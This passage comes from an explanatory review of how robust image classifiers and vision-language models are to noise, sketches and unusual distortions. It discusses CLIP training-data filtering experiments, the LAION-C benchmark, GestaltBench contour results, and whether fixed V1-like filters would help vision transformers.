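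| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student, a convolutional network | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Error consistency corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.25.

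The first two rows have the same architecture, so the gain of 11.8 points must come from the training, which differed in both the labels and the number of images. But training on web data doesn't guarantee robustness, since a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer did poorly on most of the tests.

Robustness to noise does not require web data either. SimCLR networks, which learn from ImageNet without labels, did unusually well on uniform noise. Their training images had random crops, colour changes and blur, but no added noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained with labels and the same alterations did about as well, so the alterations explain the gain. This agrees with the augmentation results on ImageNet.

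The more accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people outperformed the models, but not on the other 12. Noisy Student has the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest error consistency, so it presumably recognises noisy objects differently from people.

### Removing near-copies of the test sketches

If web-trained models do well on sketches only because they have seen similar ones, deleting those from the training set should ruin their accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023, measuring the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors, which reflects both content and style.

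Similarity did go with accuracy. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of test sketches whose closest match in LAION was distant ($s=0.38$) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. But sketches with many close matches may also show common objects in a conventional way, which would make them easier in any case. A causal test requires retraining:

1. For each test sketch $t_i$, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity $s_i$.
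2. Delete every LAION image $x$ for which $s(t_i,x)>s_i$.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

After the second step, no test sketch has a closer match in the web collection than in ImageNet. The rule deleted 8.3 million of 201 million images. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch but barely changed on ordinary ImageNet photographs (68.7% to 68.3%).

A network trained only on ImageNet that matched the web-trained model's accuracy on photographs would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. Near-copies therefore account for about 5 of the 36 points by which the web-trained model leads. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and variety of the training data must matter more than the near-copies.

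Variety can include other drawings, though. The filter removes a sketch of a dog if it closely resembles a test sketch, but keeps drawings of dogs in other styles and drawings of most other things. A year later, the same five authors and two others found that at least 6.4% of the images left by a stricter version of the filter, based on six test sets, were renditions, or more than 10 million images.

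### Removing drawings altogether

The 2024 experiment therefore removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, and 12,000 from common test sets. They classed an image as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Collages, pictures of text and photographs with large drawn elements went into a third, "ambiguous" group.

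They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged there. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They left out the other 127 million or so because their classification was too uncertain. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained many images of the wrong kind.

Finally, they trained the same small CLIP model on different sets of 57 million images. "Renditions" in the table is the average over seven cleaned test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, paintings and quick doodles.

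| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without drawings was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample. The model trained on natural images was the best of the four on photographs, so its low accuracy on renditions wasn't simply a result of learning less overall. The ratio of accuracy between the two kinds of training set stayed about the same as the sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs didn't close the gap.

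The random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures, which may contribute to its score. But the two mixed sets contain only clear photographs and clear renditions, and they score at least as high. The filter has 98% precision, so about a million of the 57 million "natural" images could be something else, and a set with no drawings at all might score even lower than 17.8%.

Together, the two experiments show that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on a close copy of it, but only if it has trained on drawings of some kind. It's still unclear how far this transfer reaches. Neither experiment answers a question that Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised in 2023, which is whether a model trained on drawings of cats but only photographs of dogs could recognise a drawing of a dog. Training on photographs also helps with drawings. In the 2024 study, a model that had trained on more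 photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

The images were filtered by style, so the results don't show how much of CLIP's accuracy on noisy photographs comes from noisy training images. A similar experiment for noise would need a classifier that finds noisy and blurred photographs in LAION.

### Corruptions that are rare even on the web

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the test. LAION-C applies six new distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories:

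- Mosaic: replaces small tiles with other photographs of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines: redraws the picture as short, bent line segments in the local average colour.
- Glitched: shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard: brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid.
- Geometric shapes: covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
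- Stickers: pastes in 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The LAION-C paper uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to two collections of images, to check that its corruptions are less familiar than those of ImageNet-C. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Nineteen people classified the LAION-C images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each, far longer than in the 2021 study.

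| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
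| Shapes | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Chance is 6.25%, so the ResNet-50 is practically guessing on stickers, even though it correctly sorts 81.2% of clean photographs into 1,000 categories. The two EVA models, which are large vision transformers, beat the average person by about 20 points. This is the best evidence that large models have become more robust to changes they haven't trained on, and that their ImageNet-C scores aren't due entirely to familiarity with such images.

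The models' largest leads over people are on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Many large transformers are trained to reconstruct pictures with parts hidden, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with shapes and stickers. If so, those two distortions aren't entirely new to the models. At the highest strength, stickers cover 92% of the object, and some models still name it, probably from what remains of the background. On mosaics and glitched images, which disturb the whole picture, the best person is slightly ahead of both EVA models.

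The mosaics would also be a good test for fixed filters. Each tile has roughly the right average colour, so the picture's coarse structure survives, but all its fine detail is misleading. Blurring over a tile or two should remove most of the false detail, as squinting does. Li and colleagues list separate scores for 18 models, none of which has a fixed front end.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

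GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores above are weak evidence of how newer systems perform. Both are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Newer models of this kind do well on some contour images and fail almost completely on others.

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 11 vision-language models. One test uses images that are close to contour drawings. A program converts photographs of animals to greyscale, raises the contrast, reduces them to black and white and deletes parts, which leaves sparse pieces of contour. A second test rebuilds the animals from a grid of text symbols, and a third uses an image generator to hide an animal's shape in a landscape or other scene. Each model had to describe the image, with a hint that the target was an animal.

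| | Photographs | Sparse contours | Text symbols | Hidden in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 81.4% | 88.2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.8% | 82.4% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 72.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76.9% | 53.6% | 0% | 3.1% |
| People | – | 71.4% | 68.6% | 80.0% |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but these are the most recent scores of this kind. In 2018, VGG-19 had the right label among its top five answers for only 5% of outline drawings. The images and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but sparse contours are no longer a general obstacle.

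The first two columns cover different sets of images, so the models' higher scores on contours don't show that they find contours easier than photographs. Pu and colleagues made contour versions of all 800 photographs and kept the 306 that people could recognise and that had no serious defects. The photograph column covers all 800, including animals that may be hard to name. The human figures are also rough, because only seven people took each test and each answered five questions. A score of 71.4% means 25 correct answers out of 35, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. GLM-5V-Turbo's 17-point lead over people is probably real, but GPT-5.5's score is statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

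The last two columns look like the failure that Baker and colleagues described in older networks. When the local pieces are letters or rocks and trees, only their arrangement shows the animal, and most models miss it. A model that describes the landscape correctly but never mentions the animal also scores zero, so the open-ended question might explain the low scores. Pu and colleagues checked this by giving people and three models the same questions on 60 items from all 12 of their tests. The models answered 18 to 30% correctly and people 67%. In another experiment, people and the same three models were asked to select every image in a grid of nine that contained a named target. People chose exactly the right set in 66% of trials and the models in 21%, so the models often failed even when told what to look for.

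Progress between versions is uneven. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1 on both contours and symbols, although it was slightly better on photographs.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026) compares 45 models with a panel of ten people on silhouettes. It gives GPT-5.4 Pro a human-likeness score of 0.865, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.833, GPT-5.5 0.800 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.772. These scores measure agreement with the answers people gave, not accuracy, so they can't be compared with the silhouette results of older networks.

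Hand-drawn sketches seem to remain harder. Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues reported in *O3SLM* (November 2025) that large vision-language models struggle with them. They attributed this to the lack of a large training set that combines sketches, photographs and instructions, and built one. Their explanation agrees with the filtering experiments, since it implies that the remedy is training on drawings.

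In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) asked such models where a named part of an object was and recorded which regions of the picture the models' attention selected. As the images went from photographs to increasingly sparse drawings, attention fell on the right part less often, though it stayed almost as concentrated. Nine models could also put an object's parts in the order in which people usually draw them, but tests with a blank, missing or wrong sketch showed that this ability came from the language model, which had evidently learned that people draw a cup before its handle. A correct answer about a sketch is therefore weaker evidence of vision than a correct label from an image classifier.

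Recent results on noise mostly concern questions about photographs. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (November 2026) reports a multimodal model's accuracy on GQA, a standard set of these questions, at three levels of Gaussian noise. Without any image repair or retraining, the model got 59.3% at the mildest level, 60.9% at the middle one and 58.3% at the strongest. Blur lowered accuracy a little more, to 55.3% at the strongest level. Noise of this strength evidently makes little difference, but the test is less demanding than naming one of 1,000 categories, because many of the questions don't depend on fine detail and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) applies Gaussian, shot and impulse noise to the same questions, and *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the corruptions of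 ImageNet-C to a wider range of tasks. Both papers use kinds of corruption that web collections already contain.

### Fixed filters in transformers and at web scale

A brief search found no test of fixed early filters in a vision transformer or in any model trained on web-scale data, though one may exist. The nearest match is *FViT* (2024), which puts Gabor filters into a vision transformer as an alternative to self-attention, the step that combines information from different image patches. The filters are meant to need less computation, but training adjusts them, so they aren't fixed. The largest tests of fixed filters used ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and the web-scale dataset LAION-400M is about 300 times that size.

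One good reason to think that such filters would add little to a large model is that some models have outperformed people on noisy images without them. Geirhos and colleagues had mixed feelings about this. They wrote that training standard models on far more data has "an intellectually disappointing element", given the many ideas from neuroscience for better architectures. They cited VOneNet and the Bristol group's fixed filters as examples.

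A second reason lies in how a vision transformer begins. The CLIP model in the filtering experiments cuts a 224-pixel picture into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and multiplies each patch $x_p$ by a learned matrix:

$$e_p=Wx_p+b.$$

Each row of $W$ is in effect a filter 32 pixels wide. Much of the Gabor filters' advantage under noise came from their size. In the earlier example, a large Gabor filter had nearly seven times the best signal-to-noise ratio that a 3 × 3 filter can reach, and a 32 × 32 filter can reach nearly eleven times that 3 × 3 limit. A transformer can therefore learn first filters that average out noise as well as a large Gabor filter does, although it won't necessarily do so.

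The argument from scale is weaker for drawings. The 2024 filtering experiment shows that the gains came from training on drawings, and that more photographs were no substitute. An architectural prior might compensate where no collection contains the kind of image a system will meet, and might also reduce the number of drawings needed. The evidence for this comes from small experiments, such as the PACS study and the robots that learned objects from a few pictures, and the results on ImageNet-Sketch give reason to doubt it.

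A direct test looks feasible. One could train CLIP on the 57 million natural images with and without a fixed front end and compare the two models on the cleaned renditions. Without a front end, the model scores 17.8%, and adding drawings to the training data raises the score to about 40%, so the experiment would show how much of the 22-point gap early filters can close. Fitting the filters to the transformer shouldn't be difficult. VOneNet's filter bank moves 4 pixels at a time, which turns a 224-pixel picture into a 56 × 56 grid, and each of the transformer's patches would cover 8 × 8 grid positions. Piper and colleagues similarly adapted the filters to Tiny ImageNet's 64-pixel images by moving them 2 pixels at a time. The experiment should include a bank of coarse filters as well as a faithful copy of V1, because the coarse filters did better on drawings in the small studies.

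The other defence of fixed filters is that they could make a model's vision more like ours, whatever their effect on accuracy. Models do have room to improve in this respect. On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people was only about 0.15 to 0.45, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models' gains in accuracy have not made them more human-like. But error consistency compares final answers, and one can't assume that making the first stage of processing more like V1 would make a model's mistakes more human. VOneNet's internal noise, for example, changed its robustness a great deal without changing how well it predicted V1 responses.
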